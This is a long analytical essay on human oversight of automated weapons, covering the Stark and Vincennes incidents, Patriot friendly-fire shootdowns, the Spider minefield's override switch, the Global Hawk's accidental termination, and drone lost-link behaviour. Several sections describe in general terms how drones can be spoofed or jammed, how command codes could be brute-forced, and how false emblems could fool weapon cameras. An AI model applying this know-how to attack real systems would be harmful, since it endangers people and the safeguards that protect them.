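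Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of USS Coontz, an American destroyer. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself and, while they waited for an answer, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile on its launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards them. The U.S. Naval Institute cites the crew's response to show what the Stark's officer should have done, but this is only one encounter, and nobody knows whether the pilot intended to fire.

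The Stark's crew had reasons to be relaxed. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, but they had never attacked an American warship. Iraq was nearly an ally, and the briefings had made officers wary of shooting down a friendly aircraft. The rules still left them free to act, since the standing orders said the force did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The crew held back because they expected this flight to pass by like the others.

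The sailor who watched for missile radar signals had also turned off the audible warning, because it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. The warning might not have sounded that night anyway, since the equipment may have misidentified the Exocets.

The inquiry blamed the captain, Brindel. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have prevented the first hit. According to the newspaper's *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel admitted deficiencies in the watch but mainly blamed radars and electronics that "did not function as advertised". He may be right that the sensors missed the missiles, but the radar followed the aircraft continuously from 21:01 until the first missile hit.

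Iraq was not trying to exploit any of this, but an enemy could. It could fly aircraft harmlessly past a ship on the same route every day until the crew stopped preparing for an attack, and then attack from that route. It would need only patience and some knowledge of when the crew usually keeps its weapons on standby, not a jammer or stolen code.

### The opposite mistake a year later

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking Iranian fighter and shot it down over the same waters, killing all 290 people on board. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff named the "STARK tragedy" among the events that formed the background. The memory of the Stark probably played some part in the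 captain's decision to fire, though the endorsement doesn't prove that it made him fire sooner.

The captain of the Vincennes made the decision to fire himself. Human approval worked as intended, but the people giving it had misidentified the aircraft. Keeping a weapon in manual mode protects other aircraft only if the crew has information that the computer lacks, or at least interprets the same data more carefully.

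### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries operated under much less restraint in the Iraq war of 2003. They were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries' operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

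This worked well against missiles. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and the Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. The crew could have held fire, but their training had not prepared them to look for false alarms. A day or so later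 the pilot of an American F-16 found a Patriot radar tracking his aircraft, mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired on it.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April a crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to later accounts, their headquarters told them to bring the launchers to "ready", apparently so that they could fire if necessary. But the battery's computer was still in automatic mode, and it fired interceptors as soon as the launchers became available. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, published by Arms Control Wonk, names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

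The standby order failed because it held back only the launchers. The computer still had authority to fire, so ending the standby also gave consent to the launch. The people involved seem to have thought of readying the launchers and consenting to a launch as separate steps. Switching the computer to manual as well would have been safer, because a person would still have had to decide whether to fire once the launchers were ready. But that decision would have taken time, during which a real ballistic missile might have got through.

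### Why so few errors still killed people

The Patriot batteries' error rate was low relative to the number of coalition sorties but high relative to the number of targets they engaged. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But Patriots engaged only nine real missiles, so two of the eleven known targets in the board's account, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft.

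The difference comes from the ratio of friends to enemies, which the board put at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate means that a large share of the targets identified as hostile are friendly. The board added that up to 60 batteries could together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. It called the automatic design a poor match for this war, but said crews would need it against heavy missile attacks.

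A general order to hold fire would have saved the three aircrew but left up to nine ballistic missiles unopposed. Some might have landed in empty desert and others on a crowded camp. Commanders who had to choose one setting for the whole war could not have known which loss would be greater.

The board also blamed equipment problems unrelated to the choice of mode. The IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and a battery often had little information from other radars. A Patriot crew deciding whether to use its veto therefore had to rely on a missing radio reply and a symbol on one screen. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the panel nevertheless judged Patriot a "substantial success", which is fair for the missile defence it was sent to provide.

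### Can a supervisor use a veto in time?

Replacing approval with a veto does not give the supervisor more time to think, but it changes what happens if time runs out. A weapon that needs approval does not fire, and the missile may hit the ship, while a weapon that fires unless vetoed may hit friendly forces.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures the danger of a late veto by how much damage the weapon can do before a supervisor corrects it. If a supervisor takes four seconds to notice that a Phalanx has a wrong target and press the button, the gun can fire 200 rounds in that time.

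Scharre regards a human who approves each engagement as a natural fail-safe, because the weapon stops after each attack and waits for approval. This would limit the damage from a fault that made a battery fire at one aircraft after another. It protects less against a single wrong launch. One such launch killed the Tornado's crew, even though the Patriot's operators were trained and had time to question it.

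Attention is a further problem, which laboratory experiments have measured. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh describe two experiments with 40 volunteers, who worked on a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, the volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with faults, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability was constant for half of them and varied for the others. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was much worse at catching the system's failures. In the second experiment, the volunteers only had to monitor the system, and they caught its failures efficiently whether its reliability was constant or varied.

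The experiment used volunteers at a simulator, who did not fear for their lives as soldiers do, so it can't show how many bad launches a Patriot crew would stop. But its results fit what happened in both wars. The Patriot software identified almost every aircraft correctly, and people stop checking a system that is almost always right. On the Stark, one officer was covering both the watch in the operations room and the weapons console.

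The experiment also suggests that supervisors do better when monitoring is their only task. Because of the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over a battery's major actions, and wrote that this would require changes to the software, displays and training. For example, a display could show why the computer has classified a track as a missile and how long the crew can safely wait before firing. Exercises could include false tracks so that crews practise refusing to fire. The board's report describes no trial of such changes, so it is unknown how many seconds they would save.

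No display can help a crew that has no time to decide. A common answer is to let the computer fire at missiles by itself but require approval to fire at aircraft. That rule would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18 in 2003, because the computer had classified both as missiles. The board therefore also asked for safe return corridors, which are agreed routes for friendly aircraft flying home. A crew can check whether a track lies inside a corridor without relying on the computer's classification.

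## Remote-controlled minefields and the Spider override

Unlike a Patriot battery, an ordinary antipersonnel mine has no crew who can look at a screen before it fires. It explodes when somebody steps on it or pulls its tripwire, whether that person is an enemy soldier, a friendly one or a farmer years after the war. In the late 1990s the US military began work on a minefield, later named Spider, that would fire only when a soldier ordered it to. Its designers then considered adding a switch that would let the munitions fire without that order.

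The Spider project began because of the Ottawa Convention of 1997. The treaty bans antipersonnel mines, including those that destroy themselves after a set time, but allows munitions that a soldier sets off by command. The United States did not sign, but President Clinton said it would if the Pentagon found alternatives by 2006, both for the mines in Korea and for systems that mix antipersonnel and antitank mines. The Pentagon commissioned a study, the National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), which assessed Spider under its working name, NSD-A.

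### How Spider works

Soldiers place Spider's control units by hand. A field has up to 63 units, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, and each holds up to six small grenade launchers, for a maximum of 378. Human Rights Watch's *US Senators Move to Stop Landmine Production* (2006) describes an earlier version that let one soldier monitor up to 84 munitions.

Each unit throws out tripwires. If someone touches a wire, the unit sends an encrypted signal to the operator's laptop, and the operator decides whether to fire. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* puts the radio's range at about 1.5 kilometres, or about 4 with a relay. A touched wire doesn't reveal who touched it, so the Army also uses observation and listening posts to identify intruders.

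Friendly troops can cross the field as long as the operator doesn't fire. A planned upgrade to the Hornet, an antitank mine of the same period, was to let an operator turn a minefield off by radio, let friendly troops or civilians through and turn it on again. While the field was on, however, the mines would attack without an operator's command.

Enemy jamming of the radio therefore has opposite effects on the two designs. A Hornet field that is on stays on, because the jamming blocks the order that would let friendly troops cross. A Spider field can't fire, so the attackers can walk through it.

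### The operator as a weak point

The National Research Council committee favoured human control because it should reduce deaths among civilians and friendly troops. But it listed five weaknesses of a minefield that depends on an operator. The field stops working if the enemy kills or disables the operator or disrupts the radio link. In a chaotic attack, one person may be unable to keep up with the incoming data. Bad weather and rough terrain can degrade sensors such as video cameras, and an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages circuits, could knock out sensors and radios.

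Attackers who reach the minefield can bring a jammer much closer to the munitions than the operator is, so its noise can easily drown out an order to fire, even an encrypted one.

The committee also considered a French system, Sphinx-Moder, which connects its firing panel to the launchers with 150 metres of cable. A cable would avoid the jamming, but the operator has to stay within 150 metres of the launchers and is easier for the enemy to kill there.

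The longer each decision takes, the sooner an operator becomes overloaded. Suppose 40 attackers cross the tripwires in two minutes and the operator needs ten seconds to check each alert and fire. The operator deals with 12 alerts and misses 28. However, Spider can fire several munitions at once, and in an obvious mass attack there is little need to check every alert. The job is harder when soldiers advance among fleeing civilians, which is also when firing without a human decision would do the most harm.

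Despite these weaknesses, the National Research Council committee concluded that Spider could give US forces advantages similar to or greater than those of the old M14 and M16 mines, even without the switch. This was an informed opinion, as the committee had no time or money for its own modelling or simulations and called its analysis "admittedly subjective". It scored 15 systems that might be ready by 2006, six of them for use against soldiers on foot. A system got 0 for the basic military requirements if it met all of them at least as well as the existing mines, and a negative score if it fell short on any. The committee also listed the operator's reaction time as unknown, though this largely determines how often consent would come too late.

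One of its suggestions was to put a belt of sensors further out to give operators more warning. Without it, they would have to stay fully alert at all times and react almost instantly, which the experiments on complacency in the previous section suggest people do badly.

### The case for the override

The US commander in Korea asked for a way to take the soldier out of the loop, for example when he expected an attack by an overwhelming force. Software could provide this through a "battlefield override switch". Once the operator turned it on, the munitions would fire at whoever triggered them and would destroy themselves after four hours.

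The committee reported three arguments for the switch:

- A very large enemy force might present more targets than the operator could handle.
- Troops withdrawing under fire could leave the field active behind them, to delay the enemy without leaving a soldier there.
- In thinly defended sectors, the munitions could protect antitank mines that nobody was able to watch.

The argument about withdrawal seems the strongest, because the alternatives are to leave a soldier behind or to give up the field.

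The override would have been of limited use against a dead operator or a cut link, because the operator had to turn it on while still alive and with a working radio. A cautious commander would therefore have to turn it on early, before knowing who was coming. A jammer could then prevent the crew from returning the field to human control, and they might be unable to protect civilians who walked into it.

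The only override the committee describes is a switch that the operator turns on. The designers could instead have programmed the munitions to start firing on contact whenever they lost the operator's signal, much as some drones now carry on when jamming cuts their link. But then an enemy jammer or a flat laptop battery could have armed the field while a friendly patrol was inside it.

### The case against it

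Opponents argued that the switch made Spider an ordinary antipersonnel mine. In The American Prospect's *Along Came Spider* (2006), Scott Stedjan of the United States Campaign to Ban Landmines called it "another conventional landmine with a switch". The committee also wrote that Spider would not comply with the Ottawa Convention when the switch was used. The Army's claim that Spider is not a landmine rests on the same distinction between using it with and without the switch. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepts the claim only if the human remains in the loop and soldiers collect the munitions afterwards.

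The treaty also forbids its members to help anyone use antipersonnel mines. By September 2000 every NATO country except the United States and Turkey had signed it, so the override would probably have caused legal problems for allies fighting beside American troops.

Supporters could reply that the four-hour limit removes the main humanitarian objection to landmines, that they go on killing for years. The committee judged that the self-destructing mines the United States already had were no more dangerous to civilians than other weapons of war. It also warned that some alternatives allowed by the treaty might be less humane. This is a serious point about the years after a war, but the limit does not protect a family that flees across the minefield in the first hour.

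Human control doesn't guarantee that the operator will recognise civilians either. When Human Rights Watch examined a related system called Matrix in 2005, it asked how a soldier could positively identify a target from a great distance. Removing Spider's override doesn't solve that problem, but it does let the operator hold fire when in doubt.

### How the Army gave up the override

The committee took no position on the switch. It had heard that both versions of the software were technically feasible and concluded that "the issue is really political". It advised the Pentagon to develop both at once, so that the president could decide. It also advised looking for an override that the treaty would allow, but did not describe one.

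In August 2005 Human Rights Watch urged that Spider receive further funding only if the feature was removed. Congress had budgeted more than $300 million for 907 Spider systems, but at the end of 2005 it halted production and urged the Army to review the weapon's "indiscriminate effects", according to The American Prospect. A Senate bill introduced in 2006 would have banned the purchase of any weapon designed to be set off by its victim.

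In August 2006, Human Rights Watch still described the override as part of Spider. By 2010, DOT&E had reported that Spider "no longer has the capability to engage targets autonomously" and that a programme to make up for the loss had begun in fiscal year 2008. The Army therefore seems to have abandoned the feature between August 2006 and September 2008, before the field tests of 2009 and 2010.

DOT&E gives no reason, but Lieutenant Colonel O'Neal Williams, an Army product manager, later cited national landmine policy as the reason in Shephard Media's *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)*: "A person in the loop has to actually press the button to detonate it."

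That can't be the whole explanation. The policy in force when the Army dropped the override dated from 2004. According to DOT&E's summary, it ended the use of long-lasting mines after 2010 and required their replacements to destroy or deactivate themselves. A Spider that destroyed itself after four hours would apparently have met that requirement. The Bush administration had also decided not to join the Ottawa Convention, so the treaty alone did not force the change. Pressure from Congress, which controlled the money, probably played a large part.

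### What the tests found

In May 2010 soldiers tested Spider without the override at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri. They set up the field on time, maintained it and achieved lethal effects against a simulated enemy in 15 of 16 missions. DOT&E called the weapon effective, provided that the operator and observers communicated efficiently and had clear rules for when to fire. An enemy could therefore also attack the link between observer and operator. The published results don't mention jamming or the loss of an operator, which were the committee's main worries.

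A Spider control unit is designed to stop working if someone tampers with it. In the test, 22 of 43 new units shut down in this way although nobody had tampered with them. DOT&E blamed the complexity of the software and safety features. Spider's own users caused these stops by accident, and an enemy who could reach a unit could cause one deliberately. Only nine of 30 units met the Army's requirement for reuse, and DOT&E judged Spider "not operationally suitable".

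Keeping a human in control also requires batteries. A platoon running 20 control units and a relay for 60 hours might use up to 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400.

The Army had already sent out the first Spider systems under an urgent release in fiscal year 2009, and it approved Spider for general use in fiscal year 2013, according to a later DOT&E report. In October 2018, the Army tested an upgraded control unit at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. DOT&E reported cyber vulnerabilities in the upgraded system and later reported fixes for most of them.

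### Landmine policy in 2026

US policy on antipersonnel mines has changed repeatedly since the Army dropped the override. In 2020 the Department of Defense allowed commanders to use self-destructing antipersonnel mines outside Korea. The Biden administration limited antipersonnel mines to the Korean Peninsula again in 2022. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed that policy in a memo from the renamed Department of War (2025).

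Hegseth's interim rules set no geographic limits and let regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup feature that deactivates them. Officials had 90 days to recommend a permanent policy, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. The interim rules apply until Hegseth signs a replacement.

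The most important change for Spider is that Hegseth's rules don't require antipersonnel mines to have a human in the loop. An earlier policy did, according to an article on the website MilitarySpot about the Army's plans for newer minefields. The new rules encourage the armed services to consider systems that troops can activate remotely when a threat is near and deactivate when it has passed, but a minefield of that kind could still fire on contact while it is on. An override like the one planned for Spider would apparently be acceptable under these rules if the munitions had the required backup. The memo doesn't mention Spider, and it is unclear how many the Army still has ready for use.

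One of Hegseth's arguments for mines is that they let fewer troops delay an enemy. Spider reduces that advantage because people have to watch the minefield for as long as it is in use. Critics deny that the United States needs the mines. In the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the country faced no military threat for which mines were "on balance useful".

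American forces may already have used mines under the new rules. The campaign against landmines cites images suggesting that American forces dropped Gator antivehicle mines from the air in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The Army had wanted to replace Gator with a minefield that soldiers could turn off to let people through. With Gator, the pilot chooses before release whether the mines self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the National Research Council describes no other way to stop them.

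## Drones halted by signals their commanders did not send

A Spider operator's radio reaches a few kilometres, but an aircraft at high altitude can receive signals from transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, including some whose operators don't know the aircraft is there. In March 1999 such a signal destroyed a prototype of the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, with no enemy involved.

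### A test signal from Nevada

On 29 March the Global Hawk prototype took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and flew over the neighbouring range at China Lake. Staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada were preparing for a later Global Hawk exercise and did not know that one was already in the air. *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the flight tests, reports that Nellis tested its flight termination code, a radio command that ends a flight for safety reasons, and that the aircraft "responded exactly as designed" (Drezner and Leonard, 2002).

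The drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral dive, surprising the F-16 crew escorting it, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) reports that the drone crashed inside a restricted area without catching fire and injured nobody.

Drezner and Leonard put the loss at $45 million for the aircraft and its payload, which included the programme's only integrated set of sensors. The programme lost another optical and infrared sensor in a taxiing accident that December, and the Air Force finished its demonstration flights without representative optical and infrared images.

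The Nellis transmitter was more than 250 kilometres away, Norris reported in the magazine Flight International. Its signal could reach the drone because the drone was flying so high. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* gives the altitude as 41,000 feet, or about 12.5 kilometres. On a smooth earth of radius *R*, an aircraft at height *h* has a line of sight to the ground out to about √(2*Rh*), which here is √(2 × 6,371 × 12.5), or 400 kilometres. At a height of one kilometre, the line of sight would extend only 113 kilometres. The Air Force's rules dated from a time when aircraft flew lower. They required ranges to coordinate frequencies only within their own training area, according to a follow-up in Flight International, and Edwards and Nellis were in different areas.

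People had chances to catch the mistake. The contractor, Ryan, was repeating a flight on Monday that it had aborted three days earlier, and according to the accident report, it had not followed the notification procedures for the new date. But some of the people Drezner and Leonard interviewed said Ryan had told the right office at Edwards, where the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave that day. Once the signal arrived, neither the drone's onboard systems nor its operators on the ground could override it.

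### How a termination receiver works

The destruct receiver on a test missile is one kind of termination receiver, and drones can carry termination receivers too. In older American systems, when the receiver detects the right sequence of radio tones, it either triggers a safety device that may set off explosives or signals the flight controls to land or crash the vehicle.

The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002), written for the bodies that run US test ranges, describes the main protection in these systems, which is to overpower stray signals. The systems use frequency modulation, like FM radio, and an FM receiver locks onto the strongest signal it can detect. Ranges therefore transmit at kilowatts of power, so that a stray signal would have to be stronger still to get through. This works only while the range's transmitter is on and the aircraft can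 receive its signal.

It is unclear exactly how that protection failed in 1999. The manufacturer told Norris that a banking turn had made the drone lose a carrier signal that would have kept the termination system from activating. But according to the follow-up in Flight International, no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. Both accounts can be true only if the carrier came from somewhere else, and neither article mentions another source.

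The tones offered little security. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes the standard system as three tones in a simple logical sequence. Some flights used a "high alphabet" system with a longer pattern drawn from eleven characters. The National Security Agency assigned the pattern and the ranges kept it secret, but neither system encrypted its messages. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) has since dropped its sections on high-alphabet receivers.

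Range safety officers had less reason than an army to worry about false stops, because their job is to protect people on the ground, and a drone that crashes inside an empty restricted area hurts none of them. According to a NASA bulletin on crewed rockets (2023), the Space Force's range does not require anyone to monitor the safeguards against accidental termination during flight, because such an accident threatens neither the public nor the ground crew. For a range, a termination system that fails is far worse than one that triggers by mistake, but a commander who took the same equipment to war would have to worry about both.

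### What the newer system checks

The Range Commanders Council began studying a better system in April 2000, partly because of the Global Hawk crash. NASA's inspector general was also pressing for low-cost encryption. A second false stop occurred in November 2001, during the study. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) records that an "inadvertent destruct action" ended the flight of an Army target missile about 55 seconds after launch.

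The study's design sends each command as a 64-bit block. Sixteen bits identify the range, four the transmitter and 20 the vehicle. Twelve hold a counter, six hold the command, and the rest have other uses. The ground station encrypts the whole block with a secret key. The receiver decrypts it and checks that the 40 identifying bits match the expected values.

Encryption makes this check hard to defeat because changing even one bit of the encrypted block scrambles the whole decrypted message. An enemy without the key therefore cannot alter only the command in an old message. Their best option is to send random blocks and hope that one decrypts to the right 40 bits. Each attempt has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The counter guards against replays of recorded messages.

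Encryption alone might not have saved the Global Hawk. Nellis was preparing to control Global Hawk flights, and the council considered it acceptable to use one key for several missions, so under the new system Nellis might have held a valid key for the aircraft over China Lake. The range and vehicle numbers would then have been the only protection, and they work only if someone has set them correctly. A drone that crosses eight ranges has to accept eight range numbers, which by the council's calculation reduces its protection from 40 bits to 37. A test command sent at the wrong moment would also pass the authentication check.

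The change was also slow. Tow and Arce (2008), in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, report that a range demonstrated the new equipment by destroying an air-to-air missile in flight. Production equipment first flew in July 2010, more than eleven years after the crash. By March 2011 the system had supported about 80 ground and flight tests, and Tow reported no failures.

### How long a code is long enough

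Frankel's calculation for nuclear missiles allowed an enemy 100 guesses. A drone may spend hours within range of enemy transmitters, so the enemy could make many more guesses.

Suppose a drone accepts a stop order only if it carries the correct 32-bit authentication tag, which is the same length as Frankel's codes. An enemy sends 1,000 guesses a second for an hour, or 3.6 million in all. The chance that one of them is right is 3,600,000 ÷ 2³², or about one in 1,200.

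For a single drone, that risk is probably smaller than the risk of engine failure. The chance that at least one drone is stopped grows with the size of the force, and is about 8 per cent if the enemy attacks 100 such drones for an hour each. If all the drones accepted the same tag for the same order, one lucky guess might stop the whole force, so each drone should have its own key.

If the receiver were designed to ignore all further orders after ten wrong tags, the enemy could send ten wrong tags on purpose and make the drone reject the crew's genuine stop. A longer tag makes guessing harder without creating this problem. Each extra bit halves the enemy's chances, so the same hour of guessing succeeds about once in 305,000 attempts against a 40-bit tag and once in five trillion against a 64-bit tag. The longer tag also lengthens the message slightly, so interference is a little more likely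 to corrupt it.

### Lost-link rules as targets

A longer authentication tag does not prevent jamming, and a termination receiver can make jamming more effective. Some ranges use an optional "fail-safe", which the Range Commanders Council describes as a circuit that ends the flight when a continuous check signal disappears. This is sensible on a test range, because an aircraft that the safety officer can no longer destroy by command may be heading for a town. Over a battlefield, however, it would let anyone with a strong enough jammer destroy the aircraft, even if its signals were encrypted.

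Most drones have milder lost-link rules, such as hovering, landing or flying home. The Global Hawk prototype would also return to land if it lost its monitor tone. These rules are meant to protect the drone or the people below it, but each gives an enemy a predictable way to stop the drone.

A drone that hovers while its crew tries to restore contact drains its battery and is an easy target for a rifle. For example, if a small drone has 30 minutes of battery power and needs ten minutes to reach its target and ten to get back, it can spare ten minutes. If a jammer holds it in a hover for longer than that, the crew will not get it back even if the link returns.

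Landing is safer for bystanders, but landing on enemy ground gives the enemy the drone, its recordings and possibly its cryptographic keys. An enemy who causes even a brief stop could then use those keys to forge later stop commands, unless the drone erases its keys or each drone has different ones.

A drone that flies home when it loses contact survives but abandons its mission, and it can lead an observer back towards its crew. If it is set to resume the mission as soon as it regains contact, it may leave the jammed area, turn round, lose contact again and repeat this until its battery runs low. The jammer's operators would then have protected the area without destroying anything. DeltaQuad's crews avoid this by letting the drone continue its mission, and heavy jamming in Ukraine has led many other designers to take the same approach.

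A drone also has to determine its position to fly home, so an enemy who can spoof its satellite navigation may be able to use the safe-return rule to steer the drone.

### Experiments on consumer drones

*Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), by a team at KAIST, a South Korean research university, is the best-known test of using false satellite signals to move drones away from their intended positions. The team studied four popular models: the DJI Phantom 3 Standard, the DJI Phantom 4, the Parrot Bebop 2 and the 3DR Solo. From field experiments and software simulations, they concluded that they could push the drones in any direction with high accuracy.

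KAIST's *Tractor beam* (2019) presents this as a defence against terrorists' drones, which it says existing methods did not deal with adequately. Shooting down a drone over a crowd, or jamming it until it falls, may injure the people the police want to protect. If the police could steer the drone, they might bring it down somewhere empty, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the method "safe-hijacking".

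False signals can briefly interrupt satellite navigation when they begin, so the drones' safety behaviour mattered. Consumer drones generally will not fly on autopilot without satellite navigation. When they lose it, some switch to a mode that keeps them steady without satellite data, while others land. They also differ in what they do once they seem to have a position again. The team sorted the drones by such characteristics and needed a different approach for each type. A drone that lands as soon as it loses satellite navigation is easy to stop but hard to steer, while one that waits for its signal to return may resume its flight using a false one.

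All four models were consumer drones from the mid-2010s, so these results do not show how military drones would respond. The consumer drones used civilian satellite signals, which have a public format and carried no authentication that such drones could check. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. A military drone may also check its satellite position against inertial sensors, which estimate movement from acceleration and rotation, or against a camera's view of the ground. An enemy can still jam the encrypted signals, but the effect would then depend on how the drone responds to losing its position.

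*Real-time Stealth GPS Spoofing Attacks On Consumer Drones* (2022), a University of Hawaii thesis, presents another framework for stealthy GPS spoofing, which exploits both the drones' control software and civilian satellite navigation. One proposed remedy for civilian drones is a traffic-management system that compares each aircraft's track with the route its owner registered and raises an alarm when they diverge, but an army has no such outside monitor over enemy territory.

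### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011 Iranian television showed what looked like a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone. Iran said its forces had brought the aircraft down by electronic means. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that the Iranians had cut the drone's communications and then used false satellite signals to make it land in Iran instead of at its base. American officials confirmed losing a drone but blamed a malfunction and denied that Iran had taken control of it.

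If the engineer's account is true, this is the most important wartime or near-wartime case of an enemy exploiting a lost-link rule. The account is open to doubt because Iran had obvious motives to claim a technical victory and claimed in early reports that it had shot the drone down. It also does not explain how Iran got past encrypted military navigation, or why the drone was using something weaker.

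The American explanation has gaps too. A broken radio link alone should not have left the drone in Iran if it was programmed to fly home, so something else must have gone wrong, and the United States has not published an investigation identifying the cause. The drone's condition doesn't show whether Iran steered it down, since a drone that glided down after a fault might also have survived mostly in one piece. The KAIST experiments show that false signals can steer some drones, but not that Iran used them on this one.

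### False signs of protection

An enemy can also stop a weapon without using a radio. Designers may program a weapon to hold fire if its camera detects a red cross, a group of children or a white flag. Anyone who knows this can paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Encryption won't prevent this, because the camera has correctly detected a red cross, even though the truck carries ammunition.

The law of war bans much but not all of this deception. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection while intending to betray that trust, for example by pretending to surrender or to be a civilian in order to ambush a patrol. The treaty permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, so an inflatable tank is lawful and a false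 navigation signal usually would be too.

A separate rule forbids any improper use of the red cross and the other protective emblems, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It covers the ammunition truck even if the crew only wanted to get past a drone. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but older treaties that bind it also prohibit treacherous killing and misuse of the emblem.

The law is less clear when an army makes a military truck look like a school bus. If it does so only to make an enemy weapon hold fire, it has arguably not killed, injured or captured anyone by the trick, and lawyers disagree about whether such disguises are lawful camouflage. Researchers have also made patterns that cause software to misidentify an object although a person would see nothing unusual. An army that puts a pattern on a tank that a computer classifies as an ambulance, but that no human would mistake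 for a red cross, might not be misusing the emblem, because lawmakers wrote these rules with human observers in mind.

A legal ban also doesn't guarantee restraint. In July 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers freed 15 hostages from FARC guerrillas. President Álvaro Uribe later apologised to the Red Cross and admitted that one of the soldiers had worn its emblem. The operation saved lives, but it also gave other armed groups a reason to distrust people wearing the emblem.

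Hospitals and ambulances could in principle carry a radio beacon with a digital signature, so that a weapon could verify their protected status the way it verifies an order. It would be hard to decide who should issue the keys, because an army that gave them to its own medical units could also give one to a tank. A neutral body might be a better issuer, but a thief could still move a beacon to another vehicle. A flat battery or jamming could also stop a real ambulance's signal, so a weapon could never treat the absence of a signal as permission to attack.

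### Should a weapon be able to refuse?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed in 2009 that armed robots should have an "ethical governor", software that would block a lethal action if it broke the laws of war. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two researchers in Australia, later argued for a narrower system. Their weapon would only recognise a short list of things it must not hit, such as the red cross or clear signs of surrender, and hold fire when it detected them, without judging whether an attack was lawful.

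The narrow version is much easier to defend because recognising a large painted emblem requires only a decent camera and software, whereas judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive requires knowledge of the commander's plans, which a munition doesn't have. The narrow version also fits Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. If a munition has lost its link, only its software can act on what its camera detects in the last seconds before impact.

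Commanders still have good reasons to dislike the idea. An enemy who learns what is on the list can put the signs on every vehicle and jam the link so that no human can correct the mistake. The commander may also know something the weapon can't detect, such as that troops have been firing from an ambulance. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military attacks, though usually only after a warning and time to comply. A weapon that always refused would then be refusing a lawful order.

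But if commanders come to rely on the software to spare hospitals, they may launch weapons into places they would otherwise have avoided. The software would then have to recognize hospitals that careful planning used to protect, and it would miss some because smoke, mud or a tear in the flag can hide an emblem.

If a person with a working link can look at the picture and override the weapon's refusal to attack, the refusal only delays the attack, and a false red cross protects a truck only until somebody notices soldiers unloading shells from it. The override has to be an authenticated order for one target, or a frustrated crew will switch off the whole list of things the weapon won't attack. If the enemy has jammed the link, the truck gets away. Designs that withdraw the weapon's permissions in steps address what it could usefully do after holding fire.

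Holding fire seems the better default when the target is a truck. The truck will usually be there to attack later, and a weapon that ignored red crosses because some were false would eventually hit a real ambulance. The choice is harder when the target is about to kill people, such as a rocket launcher with a red cross on its side and its tubes raised. A human who saw that would be entitled to attack, but designers would have to decide before launch whether the software may attack a vehicle with raised tubes despite the cross. If they allow it, the weapon could mistake a ladder on an ambulance for raised tubes and kill the patients inside.

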